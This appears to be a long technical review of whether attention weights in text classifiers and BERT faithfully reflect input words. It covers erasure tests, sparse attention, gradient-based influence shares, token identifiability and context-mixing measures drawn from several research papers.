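Serrano and Smith found in the ranked test that flat networks with a recurrent encoder lost a remarkably high fraction of their hidden states before the decision flipped. The decision flipped much sooner with a convolutional encoder, and the fraction fell steeply without an encoder. Even on Amazon, which had a long tail of reviews whose decisions took many removals to flip, at most 12.4% of reviews needed more than half of their words removed under any ranking. Switching from a recurrent to a convolutional encoder had a similar but much weaker effect in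 the hierarchical networks. They attribute the weaker effect to the small number of sentences, since a sentence and its neighbours already make up much of a text.

In several of the models with encoders, the median fraction of hidden states that had to be erased to change the decision was 1 or very close to it. States are erased from most to least attended, so the last few remaining have the smallest weights. When those weights are rescaled to sum to 1, these states still produce the original choice among five or ten classes. They probably hold information from elsewhere in the text, because the least weighted words of a long review are unlikely to settle its rating by themselves. A default class is not a good explanation, because Serrano and Smith excluded any text whose decision stayed the same even after a vector of zeros had replaced the last state.

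However, the comparison is confounded because models without an encoder also flip sooner under random erasure, which may mean that their decisions are more brittle. The single-weight results for the flat networks show roughly how large the problem is. Each figure is the percentage of texts whose decision flips, calculated by adding two cells from Serrano and Smith's tables.

| Dataset | Recurrent: largest weight | Recurrent: random | Convolutional: largest weight | Convolutional: random | No encoder: largest weight | No encoder: random |
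|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 9.3 | 0.6 | 7.2 | 1.2 | 6.5 | 1.8 |
| IMDB | 14.6 | 0.2 | 17.5 | 0.5 | 27.9 | 0.6 |
| Amazon | 7.9 | 1.1 | 8.1 | 2.9 | 27.3 | 4.1 |
| Yelp | 8.3 | 0.6 | 12.9 | 1.5 | 15.5 | 2.7 |

Without an encoder, random erasure flips at least three times as many decisions as it does with a recurrent encoder. Erasing the largest weight also flips more decisions on three of the datasets, but by a smaller factor, and it flips fewer on Yahoo Answers. The single-weight test therefore provides no evidence that the largest weight becomes more important relative to the others without mixing.

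The rise in random flips has two possible explanations. The models without an encoder are 3 to 6 percentage points less accurate, and their predictions may have narrower margins, so that any disturbance could flip them. A lack of mixing would also increase random flips. If only one hidden state holds a word's information, erasing that state loses it, whereas a recurrent network may hold it in other states as well. Comparing texts on which the models are equally confident would help to separate these explanations, but Serrano and Smith don't do this.

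The convolutional networks are a better comparison because their accuracy is within 2.4 points of the recurrent networks'. Their decisions flip much sooner in the ranked test, but on Yahoo Answers and Amazon, erasing only the largest weight flips about as few decisions as in the recurrent networks, or fewer. Local mixing would explain both results. A word can influence five hidden states in these models, so after one erasure up to four others still carry some of its information, and further erasures remove those too. In a recurrent network, every state may carry some of a word's information, as every state did for "awful" in the three-word example. Random erasure flips the convolutional networks' decisions two to three times as often as the recurrent networks', so brittleness may also account for part of the difference.

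*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) gives a starker example from specially trained models that classify biographies by gender. With attention to the gendered words set to zero, a BiLSTM still got over 99% right, while a model without recurrence got about 50%.

### Other explanations for rare flips

A text may contain the same evidence several times, as in Serrano and Smith's example of a sports question in which any one of several sentences would reveal the topic. This surely happens, and it probably explains why Yahoo Answers has so few flips even without an encoder. It explains the difference between encoders less easily, because they all receive the same texts. A recurrent network might learn to use more of the repeated evidence than a simpler model can, which would make its decisions harder to change even without mixing information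 from different words. But to account for medians close to 1, that evidence would have to be present even in the least weighted words.

**Similar hidden states.** If all the hidden states in a text are nearly the same, it makes no difference which ones the model erases. In the formula for the shift in c, the term c − h_i is then close to zero, whatever the weight. Mohankumar and colleagues measured similarity by conicity, the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of all the hidden states in the text:

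conicity = (1/T) Σ_i cos(h_i, h̄).

Across their 14 sets of results, the hidden states of ordinary one-directional LSTMs had an average conicity between 0.43 and 0.77. Vectors pointing in random directions would have a conicity between 0.02 and 0.30, with higher values for shorter texts. The hidden states are clearly alike, though calling them "nearly the same" would overstate it. If the state vectors all have the same length, their average cosine over all pairs, including each state paired with itself, is the square of the conicity, so it ranges from 0.18 to 0.59.

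Mohankumar and colleagues then ran Serrano and Smith's ranked test on these LSTMs and on two kinds of model with more varied hidden states. One has the penalty for similar states described earlier. The other subtracts from each new hidden state the part that points in the same direction as the mean of the previous ones. On several datasets, the test had to erase a large fraction of the ordinary LSTM's states before the decision flipped, but the altered models' decisions flipped much sooner. Shuffling the attention weights also changed the altered models' outputs considerably, but often had little effect on the ordinary LSTM's.

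Similarity does seem to make flips rare, but it may not be a competing explanation to mixing. If every hidden state in every text contained the same large constant vector, conicity would be high, but the constant would only add a fixed amount to each class's score, and erasing a state could flip the decision as easily as before. For erasure to have no effect, the states must point to the same class for the text at hand. The hidden state at "the" would have to point to "positive" in a positive review and to "negative" in a negative one. Since the word is the same in both, the difference can only come from the context, so the kind of similarity that protects a decision is largely a result of mixing.

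On Yelp reviews, the ordinary LSTM gave 28.6% of its attention to punctuation marks, which make up 11.0% of the tokens. With the similarity penalty, that share fell to 3.1%. Mohankumar and colleagues suggest that the hidden states may summarize the whole context rather than represent their own words.

Question answering is an exception, because the ordinary LSTM's answers flipped quickly. The model put its weight on the words that form the answer, and it could no longer give the answer once those hidden states were erased. The states must have held something about their own words that the rest of the passage could not replace. Conicity for these tasks is also fairly low, at 0.43 to 0.56. In paraphrase detection, decisions flipped late even in the altered models, which Mohankumar and colleagues attribute to the need to go through the entire sentence.

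An erasure may flip a decision because it creates an input unlike those in the model's training data, rather than because the erased information mattered. Bastings and Filippova raise this as a known problem for tests that erase parts of the input. The problem is less severe for hidden states because, after rescaling, c is still a weighted average of genuine hidden states, although the model would not have produced those weights. It is worst at the last step of the ranked test, where Serrano and Smith replace the only remaining state with zeros, so a flip at that point is weak evidence about the state itself.

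Unfamiliar inputs would cause extra flips, though, so they don't explain why there are so few. If the average of the least weighted states were strange enough to disrupt a model, the model would be unlikely to keep predicting its original class. The objection is stronger for the models without an encoder, where unfamiliar inputs are another possible reason for the rise in random flips.

Bastings and Filippova also report an argument by Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020) that attention cannot be a causal explanation. A causal explanation requires an intervention that changes one variable and leaves the others as they were, and Grimsley et al. hold that nobody can do this to attention in a deep network.

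The objection is only partly right for Serrano and Smith's models. Changing the attention weights doesn't alter the hidden states, because attention comes after the encoder. But erasing one state gives all the others more weight, because the remaining weights are rescaled to sum to 1. A flipped decision may therefore result from the loss of that state or from the greater influence of the others, which may also make up for the loss and prevent a flip. Leaving out the rescaling would create a different disturbance, since the weights would then sum to less than 1. The objection is much stronger for transformers, where changing the weights in one layer alters the hidden states in every later layer, and therefore the later attention weights. Serrano and Smith tested no transformers, and they note that other kinds of attention could behave differently.

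### Deleting the word instead

In *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) removed the word itself and reran the whole model. They used five datasets: film reviews from SST and IMDB, tweets about drug reactions, news articles and the anemia records. They placed an attention layer on top of each of five encoders, including BERT, and used two scoring functions.

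They deleted the word with the largest attention weight and counted how often the decision flipped. Then they deleted words in order of attention until the decision flipped, and repeated this second test with integrated gradients in place of attention. The last column below averages their results across the five datasets and two scoring functions.

| Encoder | Flips after deleting the most attended word | Fraction deleted before a flip, by attention | Fraction deleted before a flip, by integrated gradients |
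|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 4.8% | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| LSTM | 6.2% | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| GRU (another recurrent network) | 6.2% | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Convolutional | 9.3% | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| Word by word | 8.0% | 0.41 | 0.22 |

Deleting the most attended word rarely changes the decision with any encoder. As in Serrano and Smith's test, the recurrent networks keep the same decision through more deletions than the convolutional and word-by-word ones. Chrysostomou and Aletras take this as support for the view that attention matters more when a model's hidden states contain less context.

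The results for integrated gradients complicate that reading. Deleting words by integrated gradients flips decisions with far fewer deletions than deleting them by attention, except in BERT, but it also takes more deletions in the recurrent networks than in the word-by-word one. So a good part of the difference between encoders arises because the recurrent networks withstand the loss of words better, not because of attention. Compared with integrated gradients, attention requires deleting an additional 0.23 and 0.26 of the words in the two recurrent networks, and 0.19 in both the convolutional and the word-by-word network. Attention is thus a somewhat worse guide to the smallest set of decisive words in the recurrent networks, but it is a poor guide even in the word-by-word network, where no mixing takes place.

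The same paper multiplies each term of the weighted sum by a learned score that depends on the word but not its context. With this score added, Chrysostomou and Aletras ranked words by attention times gradient and needed to delete 20% of them for the LSTM, down from 44%. For the word-by-word network, the figure fell only from 17% to 15%. Strengthening the link between position and word helped mainly where the encoder had weakened it, although the new score also lets each word affect the output directly, which an ordinary LSTM doesn't.

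Comparing the two designs also helps test whether recurrent networks withstand erasure because they mix information across positions or because they are simply less brittle. Deleting a word removes its information from every hidden state, so mixing can't preserve it, whereas erasing a hidden state removes only what is at one position. If recurrent networks were simply less brittle, their advantage over word-by-word networks should be similar in both tests. If mixing protects them, the advantage should be larger when only hidden states are erased. It does appear to be larger. In Serrano and Smith's flat networks, the fraction fell steeply without the encoder, whereas under Chrysostomou and Aletras's word deletion it falls only from 0.56 to 0.41. The comparison is rough, since Serrano and Smith's tasks have five or ten classes and most of Chrysostomou and Aletras's have two. Neither study ran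 both kinds of erasure on the same trained models, which would show directly how much of a word's influence survives at other positions.

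## How many words shape one hidden state in a text classifier

The rarity of decision flips is only indirect evidence of mixing. Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) calculated how strongly each word of a text affects each of the encoder's hidden states in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*. They wanted to know whether attention that puts zero weight on most positions picks out a few influential words.

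Softmax gives every position a weight above zero, but sparsemax often sets some weights to exactly zero. It returns the non-negative weights summing to 1 that are closest to the raw scores. For scores of 1, 0.5 and −1, softmax gives weights of 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08, while sparsemax gives 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

### Measuring the spread of influence

Meister and colleagues trained a BiLSTM and a small two-layer transformer with both functions on IMDB, SST and 20 Newsgroups. For a hidden state h_p and a word with embedding x_j, they took the gradient of the state's length and divided by the total over all n words in the text:

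g_p(j) = ‖∂‖h_p‖/∂x_j‖ / Σ_k ‖∂‖h_p‖/∂x_k‖.

These shares sum to 1, like a row of M in the linear example. Their normalized entropy shows how widely the influence is spread:

H_p = −Σ_j g_p(j) log g_p(j) / log n.

The score is 0 if a single word has all the influence and 1 if all words have equal influence. A word-by-word encoder would score 0 on every text. This gradient would miss a word that turns the vector without changing its length, but Meister and colleagues got nearly identical results when they measured the effect on every component of the vector.

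| Model | IMDB | 20 Newsgroups | SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, softmax | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| BiLSTM, sparsemax | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Transformer, softmax | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Transformer, sparsemax | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

Sparsemax changes little. The largest difference, 0.10, is for the transformer on SST.

Each entropy can be converted to a number of equally influential words, because if k of the n words had equal influence and the rest had none, the entropy would be log k / log n. An entropy also limits the share of influence that any one word can have. For a given top share, the entropy is highest when the other words split the remainder equally, so setting that maximum equal to the actual entropy and solving for the top share gives the limit.

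The table shows the results of both calculations for the softmax models on a text of average length. The average length for 20 Newsgroups comes from *Staying True to Your Word* (Tutek and Šnajder, 2020).

| Model and dataset | Words in text | Equally influential words | Largest possible share of one word |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, IMDB | 179 | 40 | 42% |
| BiLSTM, 20 Newsgroups | 164 | 46 | 38% |
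| BiLSTM, SST | 19 | 15 | 25% |
| Transformer, IMDB | 179 | 52 | 37% |
| Transformer, 20 Newsgroups | 164 | 12 | 65% |
| Transformer, SST | 19 | 9 | 50% |

In a BiLSTM state with average entropy, no single word, including the one at the state's own position, accounts for half of the sensitivity. The transformer on 20 Newsgroups is the only model here with an average entropy low enough that one word could account for a clear majority. Individual states will differ from these averages.

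The entropies don't rule out a strong link between a position and its word. An entropy of 0.71 on IMDB could mean that the position's own token had a 42% share and each of the other 178 words had about 0.3%, or that 40 words had equal shares and the own token had none. The entropies support Meister and colleagues' conclusion that the relationship between hidden states and words is far from one-to-one, but they don't report the own token's share, which Brunner and colleagues did report for BERT.

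### Where the weights lose track of the words

Meister and colleagues then correlated the attention weights with the importance of the hidden states as well as with that of the words. Jain and Wallace had tested only the words. These are the mean values of Kendall's τ for the softmax models:

| Model and dataset | States, gradients | Words, gradients | States, leave-one-out | Words, leave-one-out |
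|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, IMDB | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| BiLSTM, 20 Newsgroups | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| BiLSTM, SST | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Transformer, IMDB | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Transformer, 20 Newsgroups | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Transformer, SST | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.33 |

In the BiLSTM, the attention weights agree well with the importance of the hidden states but poorly with the importance of the words. Both comparisons use the same model, weights and output, and only the encoder lies between the words and the hidden states, so the disagreement must arise in the encoder. The BiLSTM's low correlations in Jain and Wallace's test are therefore less likely to have come from weights that misrepresent the hidden states.

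The high values for hidden states partly follow from how the score is computed. If the final layer is linear and the attention weights are held fixed, the gradient of the score θ · Σ_i α_i h_i with respect to h_i is α_i θ. Its size is proportional to the attention weight, so τ would be exactly 1. The high values therefore do not refute Serrano and Smith's finding that erasing a heavily weighted state often changes little. They do still indicate that the correlation is lost in the encoder, where the gradient for a word picks up terms from other positions.

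The case is much weaker for the transformer. With gradients, the gap in correlation between hidden states and words is only 0.08 to 0.17. With leave-one-out, the attention weights predict the importance of words at least as well as that of hidden states, but they predict both poorly. According to a figure caption in the paper, the leave-one-out correlation is stronger for hidden states "across all models", but the numbers in the appendix contradict this.

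On IMDB, the transformer has slightly higher entropy than the BiLSTM, but its attention weights agree far better with word gradients (0.67, compared with 0.36 for the BiLSTM). Evidently, a weight can still track the word at its own position when many words influence the hidden state, perhaps because that word has much more influence than any other. A transformer layer adds its output to its input, which gives the word at each position a direct path through the encoder that an ordinary BiLSTM lacks.

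Meister and colleagues also repeated the search for adversarial weights, which are trained to differ from the originals. With the BiLSTM's encoder frozen, these weights cut accuracy on IMDB from 0.90 to 0.76. When the researchers retrained the whole model, accuracy stayed at 0.90 even though the weights differed just as much. The retrained encoder had probably moved information to the positions with higher new weights. Results for the transformer were similar, with accuracy falling from 0.89 to 0.71 when the encoder was frozen but only to 0.87 when the whole model was retrained.

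### Does sparse attention select words?

Meister and colleagues varied sparsity gradually with a version of sparsemax whose parameter λ sets more attention weights to zero as it rises. They correlated λ with the entropy of word importance, which measures how widely the output's sensitivity is spread over the words. All six correlations are negative, from −0.41 to −0.94, which implies that importance was concentrated on fewer words when attention was sparser. Yet Meister and colleagues write that the entropy increases with sparsity. The ACL proceedings version has the same six numbers and sentence, and the appendix to the other version doesn't resolve the conflict. Either the signs or the sentence is wrong. If the signs are right, sparse attention does narrow the set of influential words somewhat, although the paper also reports that the entropy remained high at every setting.

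The other argument against sparsity is that the weights agreed less with word importance as λ rose. Meister and colleagues suggest that sparse attention may cause the encoder to disperse information over more hidden states. But they plot this trend only for IMDB. In the appendix, which compares softmax with sparsemax on all three datasets, the correlation with word importance is lower with sparsemax in seven of twelve comparisons and higher in five. For the BiLSTM on SST, it rises from 0.25 to 0.45 when importance is measured with gradients. If information were dispersing, one would also expect the entropy of the hidden states to rise, but it falls slightly in five of the six cases in the first table. Their more cautious conclusion, that nobody should assume sparse attention is more interpretable without further evidence, is better supported than the claim that sparsity makes attention less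 interpretable.

Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, used a different test and reached a more favourable view of sparse attention. They gave a simple linear classifier only a few words from each text, without their order, and measured how often it predicted the decision of a recurrent classifier with attention. On IMDB, it predicted 93.1% of decisions correctly from the ten words with the most softmax attention, 86.3% from ten words chosen by gradients, and 67.3% from ten random words. With sparsemax, it predicted 93.2% from the words with non-zero weight, about 13 per review.

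The softmax and sparsemax rates aren't comparable, as Treviso and Martins warn, because they come from separately trained classifiers that make different decisions. Softmax attention and gradients can be compared because both explain the same classifier, and attention also did better with human readers. Two annotators who saw only five shuffled words from each of 200 reviews matched the classifier's decision 89.3% of the time with words chosen by attention and 73.5% with words chosen by gradients.

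Like Wiegreffe and Pinter's word-by-word model, this test shows that attended positions tend to hold informative words. Neither shows that the classifier relied on those words, since context in the hidden states can shift the weights towards them. Treviso and Martins argue that sparse attention is more faithful by construction because it drops the words with zero weight. With a recurrent encoder, however, it drops only the hidden states at those positions. In the example of "the awful film", if "film" had a weight of 1 and the other words had zero, half of the sum would still come from "awful".

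Zeros in a final attention layer can't stop words from mixing, because the mixing happens in earlier layers. In a transformer, attention is the only route between positions, so zeros in every layer could limit mixing. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, fine-tuned two language models with a penalty on the number of connections between positions, while keeping the prediction error close to its original level. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its connections and the larger OLMo-7B kept 0.44%. The few heads needed for a copying task then had patterns that were easy to read. But GPT-2 has 144 heads, and 0.22% of their connections is still roughly 10 or 20 per position, enough for words to mix over several layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists the need to fine-tune a trained model as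 the method's main limitation. The resulting weights describe the altered model, which may not work the same way as the original.

### Why a classifier's encoder loses the word

Tutek and Šnajder attribute the weak link between hidden states and input words to the training objective. Training a classifier rewards only predicting the correct class, not preserving the word at each position, so a recurrent encoder is likely to discard whatever the task doesn't need. They add that an LSTM's gates already make it tend to forget.

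To test this, they estimated the mutual information between embeddings and hidden states, adapting a method that Voita and colleagues had applied to transformers. They chose 1,000 words, collected up to a million occurrences, and sorted the embeddings and the hidden states separately into 1,000 clusters each. If a is the cluster of the embedding and b the cluster of the hidden state at the same position, the mutual information is

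I = Σ_{a,b} p(a,b) log [p(a,b) / (p(a) p(b))].

It is 0 if the hidden state's cluster gives no clue to the word, and it grows as the clue improves. For reference, Tutek and Šnajder trained a second BiLSTM that adds each embedding to the hidden state at its position. They regard its values as close to the best one could realistically get. These are the results for the most frequent words:

| Dataset | Ordinary BiLSTM | With embedding added | Ratio |
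|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 2.32 | 5.06 | 46% |
| AG News | 1.94 | 5.47 | 35% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 1.57 | 4.35 | 36% |
| IMDB | 2.46 | 5.00 | 49% |
| Anemia | 3.71 | 5.25 | 71% |

On a random sample of words the ratios are higher, from 46% to 61% on the first four datasets and 84% for anemia.

Low mutual information between a word and its hidden state doesn't necessarily mean that the state has lost the word. Clustering groups hidden states by their largest differences, and if those reflect the class of the text, smaller traces of the word won't show up. A hidden state can also lose information about its word without taking in any from other positions, as would happen if an encoder gave "good" and "great" the same vector. Tutek's doctoral thesis, *Extending the recurrent neural network model for improved compositional modelling* (2022), distinguishes the horizontal leakage of information between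 positions from a vertical blockage between a word and its own hidden state. Mutual information is mainly evidence about the blockage.

Tutek and Šnajder also ran each hidden state through the final layer alone, as if that state had all the attention, which they could do because the layer is linear. In texts that the ordinary BiLSTM classified correctly, the hidden states gave an average probability of 0.89 on AG News, 0.71 on SST and 0.63 on IMDB, where 0.5 would be undecided. In an SST sentence they plotted, most words had nearly the same probability as the whole sentence. Most words in a news article are weak evidence of its category by themselves, so the answer in their hidden states must have come from the context. This kind of similarity between hidden states would protect a decision against erasure.

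Attaching a word's embedding to its hidden state does not remove the information the state carries from other words. Shuffling the ordinary BiLSTM's attention weights lowered its F1 score on SST by 5.0 points. When Tutek and Šnajder attached the embedding to each hidden state, the drop was 4.7 points, and three of the other four datasets also showed little change. The drop grew to 18.0 points with one form of their remedy, which adds a training objective that ties each hidden state to its word.

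Tutek and Šnajder also tested deeper networks. On IMDB, shuffling the attention weights lowered an ordinary BiLSTM's score by 13.4 points with one layer, 3.8 with two and 1.4 with three. The effect also shrank with depth on SST, AG News and 20 Newsgroups. Each added layer gives information another chance to spread, which would make the placement of the weights matter less. Tutek and Šnajder call these results far from conclusive because they reused the settings chosen for single-layer networks.

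## Word identity and mixing in BERT

BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, was trained mainly to fill in masked words in ordinary text, which encourages it to preserve the words it reads more than training as a classifier would. Like other transformers, it also has skip connections, which give each word a direct path through the layers. One would therefore expect its hidden states to stay closer to their own tokens than those of a BiLSTM classifier.

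In the extended 2020 version of their paper, Brunner and colleagues examined word identity and mixing in the 12-layer BERT-base. They found that a token can almost always be identified from its own hidden state, even at the last layer, but that it typically accounts for only about a tenth of that last-layer state. The first finding supports reading an attention weight as a weight on a word, but the second counts against it.

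### Recovering the own token

The texts were 408 examples from MRPC, a collection of sentence pairs that may or may not be paraphrases, with 21,723 tokens in all. For each layer, the test has four steps:

1. Run every text through BERT and store the input embedding x_i and the hidden state h_i for each position.
2. Train a mapping g on 70% of the texts, so that g(h_i) lies close to x_i.
3. Apply g to hidden states from texts it has not seen.
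4. Compare each g(h_i) with all the input embeddings of the same text. The own token counts as identifiable if x_i is the nearest.

A linear mapping recovered 93% of tokens at the last layer when the nearest embedding was chosen by cosine similarity, which ignores vector length. Random guessing would recover 1.7%. Even without a mapping, hidden states stayed close to their own input embeddings up to layer 4, after which the success rate fell steadily. Ordinary distance worked less well, and a small neural network trained with it reached 82% at layer 11. Brunner and colleagues suspect that BERT stores identity mainly in a vector's direction.

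They also tried each mapping on the other layers. The mapping from layer 1 recovered fewer than 70% of tokens at layers 11 and 12, while the mapping from layer 12 did better on earlier layers than on layer 12 itself. Perhaps the directions that identify a token at layer 12 already do so in earlier layers, alongside other directions that later layers overwrite.

The 93% is less impressive than it seems because the search covers only the tokens of one text. The average text has 58 tokens according to the paper, although its totals imply 53. Identifying one of 58 tokens takes less than 6 bits of information, whereas identifying one of the roughly 30,000 entries in BERT's vocabulary takes about 15.

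The target also contains more than the word, because BERT's input embedding is the sum of a word embedding, a position embedding and an embedding that marks which of the two sentences the token is in. A mapping that recovered only the position could find the right candidate without any information about the word.

Some of this extra information must survive, because words often occur twice in a pair of near-paraphrases. In one MRPC pair, both sentences end with "long-term growth strategy". If the hidden state preserved only the word "strategy", the search would have two equally good candidates and pick the wrong one half the time. Brunner and colleagues argue that position can't be the whole explanation, since earlier research found that BERT discards much of the position information after layer 3, while tokens remain identifiable to the end. Their argument is reasonable, but searching plain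 word embeddings would have been a cleaner test.

In an appendix, Brunner and colleagues apply the method to neighbouring tokens by training mappings from h_i to the input embeddings one, two and three places to the left and right. These mappings recovered neighbours much less often than the token at position i, and the recovery rate fell with distance from i and with layer depth. Hidden states therefore contain information that identifies neighbouring tokens, but either less of it than for their own token or in a form that is harder to extract.

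Even this may overstate the mixing, because a state that encodes position 17 also indicates where to find the token at position 18. Brunner and colleagues found that neighbours became harder to recover, which is what the loss of positional information would cause. Mixing should make them easier to recover over at least the first few layers.

### The own token's share of a hidden state

The second measurement is a gradient. For the hidden state at position i and the input embedding of token j, the contribution is

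c_ij = ‖∂h_i/∂x_j‖ / Σ_k ‖∂h_i/∂x_k‖.

The derivative is a table of how strongly each component of h_i responds to a small change in each component of x_j, and the double bars stand for its overall size. Meister and colleagues later used a similar share for text classifiers, but Brunner and colleagues also reported c_ii, the token's own share.

| After layer | Median share of the own token | Hidden states to which another token contributes more |
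|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

Each hidden state's own input token loses most of its share in the first layer but remains the largest contributor to that state through layer 3. At the last layer, its median share is about six times what an equal split among 58 tokens would give. In a second dataset, whose texts average 11 tokens, its share is only slightly larger. An equal split would already give each token 9% there, so the own token's lead over an average token must be much smaller in short texts.

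Among the other tokens, the closest neighbours contribute the most at every depth, although distant tokens contribute more in later layers than in earlier ones. In the MRPC pair quoted above, the hidden state at "long" draws mainly on "term" and on the same words in the other sentence. Over the first few layers, then, mixing makes an attention heatmap less precise, but a weight on "long" can still point to the right phrase.

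The marker that BERT places at the start of every input is an exception. Its hidden state draws most heavily on tokens around the boundary between the two sentences, wherever that boundary is. BERT classifiers base their predictions on this state, so people often plot its attention weights.

### How a small share can identify a token

These two results are compatible. Suppose a hidden state is a blend of 58 input embeddings, with 10.7% from its own token and about 1.6% from each of the other 57. Suppose also that the embeddings all have length 1 and point in unrelated directions, as they easily can in BERT's 768 dimensions. The hidden state then has a cosine of about 0.67 with its own token's embedding and about 0.10 with each of the others. A nearest-neighbour search would find the right token without any trained mapping, although 89% of the blend comes from other tokens.

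This doesn't cover the cases in which another token contributes more to the hidden state. At the last layer, this happens for 30% of tokens, but the mapping fails on only 7%. So for at least 23% of tokens, the search succeeds even though another token contributes more. In the simple blend, it would have found the other token.

Unlike the simple blend, BERT's hidden states can keep a position's own token and its context in separate directions. The skip connection carries the token through unchanged, while each attention head multiplies what it takes from other positions by learned matrices before adding it. If a neighbour's contribution lies in different directions from the token's, a linear mapping can discard the neighbour's directions and enlarge the token's. The neighbour may then have no effect on the search, even if it has twice the token's influence on the hidden state.

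Much like the trained mapping, an attention head in the next layer can extract particular information from a hidden state. Each head applies its own matrix to the hidden states before summing them, and this matrix may pass on mainly the input token at that position or mainly its context. Identifiability shows that a head could recover the input token from the position it weights, but not whether it does, and the attention weight is the same either way.

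Brunner and colleagues conclude that one can associate most hidden states with their input tokens, for instance when interpreting attention weights, but they doubt that identifiability is enough to equate a hidden state with its token. They leave open how mixing and identifiability are related.

### Does the size of a gradient measure content?

A gradient measures sensitivity rather than content. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, object that the gradient leaves out the input vector. If h = Ax, the derivative is A for every x, even one that is close to zero or lies in a direction that A almost eliminates. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, also describe Brunner and colleagues' measure as a sensitivity measure, and multiply the gradient by the input vector to better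 approximate the input's contribution.

A hidden state that strongly encodes the presence of "not" may barely change when the embedding of "not" changes slightly, in which case the share attributed to that word would be too low.

The denominator of c_ij adds the sizes of all the gradients, so it also ignores any cancellation between influences that point in different directions. In the blend above, the own token's part has a length of 0.107. The other 57 parts partly cancel, so their sum has a length of only 0.118. The own token therefore makes up nearly half of the hidden state by length, although its share is 10.7%. In BERT, contributions from related words would cancel less, so the own token's true share may lie somewhere between these two figures.

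Kobayashi and colleagues measured lengths in this second way. They split the output of each attention block (the attention heads, the skip connection and a normalization step) exactly into a part from the vector at the same position and a part from the vectors at all other positions. The mixing ratio is the length of the second part divided by the sum of the two lengths. The table shows the ratio averaged over all tokens and layers for BERT-base and for RoBERTa-base, a retrained variant of BERT.

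| What the calculation includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Weights and the vectors they multiply | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| The same, with the skip connection | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| The same, with normalization | 18.8% | 16.2% |

Attention adds a fairly short vector to a much longer one that the skip connection carries forward. Someone looking only at the attention weights would wrongly conclude that a layer replaces almost everything at a position with context. The added vector is short partly because heads often give large weights to short vectors. *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, an earlier paper from 2020, took this into account by measuring the length of each weighted vector instead of the weight alone.

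Kobayashi and colleagues consider their low ratios consistent with the identifiability result. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) agree in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* that the small effect of attention relative to the skip connection partly explains why tokens remain recoverable despite strong mixing.

Small amounts of mixing add up across layers. If each block kept 81% of what it received, and nothing that left a position returned, a position would retain 81% of its own token after one layer, 29% after six and 8% after twelve. The calculation is crude because the mixing ratio varies by layer and vector lengths don't multiply like shares. Brunner and colleagues' medians for the same layers are 30.6%, 14.4% and 10.7%. The two sets of figures differ sharply at the first layer but are close at the last, so the low share there is probably not just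 a product of their gradient method.

Ferrando and colleagues point out that a few components of BERT's vectors take very large values and dominate any measure that squares each component. That would affect Kobayashi and colleagues' lengths, and it may also affect the size of a gradient. The mixing ratio also leaves out the feed-forward network that follows attention in each layer. This network can't bring in information from other tokens, but it can amplify or suppress what attention brought in. For this reason, *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) proposes a score for the whole layer.

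### How the training task changes what remains

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, trained the same six-layer transformer on three tasks, with the same data and initial parameters. One model predicted the next token from the previous ones, one filled in masked tokens as BERT does, and one encoded English sentences for translation into German.

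They then estimated the mutual information between input tokens and hidden states with the clustering method that Tutek and Šnajder later adapted, using 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens and 10,000 clusters at each layer.

Information about the input token fell from layer to layer in the next-token model. It fell much less sharply in the translation model, whose output depends on the exact input words. In the masked model it fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers. Voita and colleagues call the fall context encoding and the recovery token reconstruction, and they infer that the recovered information came from other tokens in the text.

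A second test gave nearly the same curves. Voita and colleagues collected 1,000 hidden states for each of 100 words, added 9,000 states of words with similar embeddings, and counted how many of each state's nearest neighbours belonged to the same word. In the next-token and translation models, occurrences of "is", "are", "was" and "were" mixed together in the upper layers, but the masked model separated them again.

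Reconstruction may be partly an artefact of the method, since clusters and nearest neighbours can miss a token's identity if it persists only in less prominent directions. Brunner and colleagues trained a mapping that can detect such directions, and they found a gradual decline in BERT rather than a dip and a recovery. The models differ too, since BERT is twice as deep as the one that showed the recovery and was also trained to judge whether one passage follows another.

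However, one of Voita and colleagues' results is hard to explain this way. During training, the masked model sometimes has to predict a token that has been replaced with a random one. At these positions, the hidden states held less information about the random token and more about the original as depth increased. An attention weight on such a position in an upper layer therefore applies to a vector that increasingly represents a word the heatmap doesn't show.

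In ordinary text, the input token and the token the model would predict are usually the same, so no one would notice. This offers another explanation of why BERT's tokens are identifiable although their own contributions are small. Some of the information that identifies a token in the upper layers may be a prediction from the context. The context would then influence the hidden state most, and the search would still find the right token. Prediction is unlikely to account for all of the 93%, since many words are hard to guess from context, but having only 58 candidates makes guessing easier.

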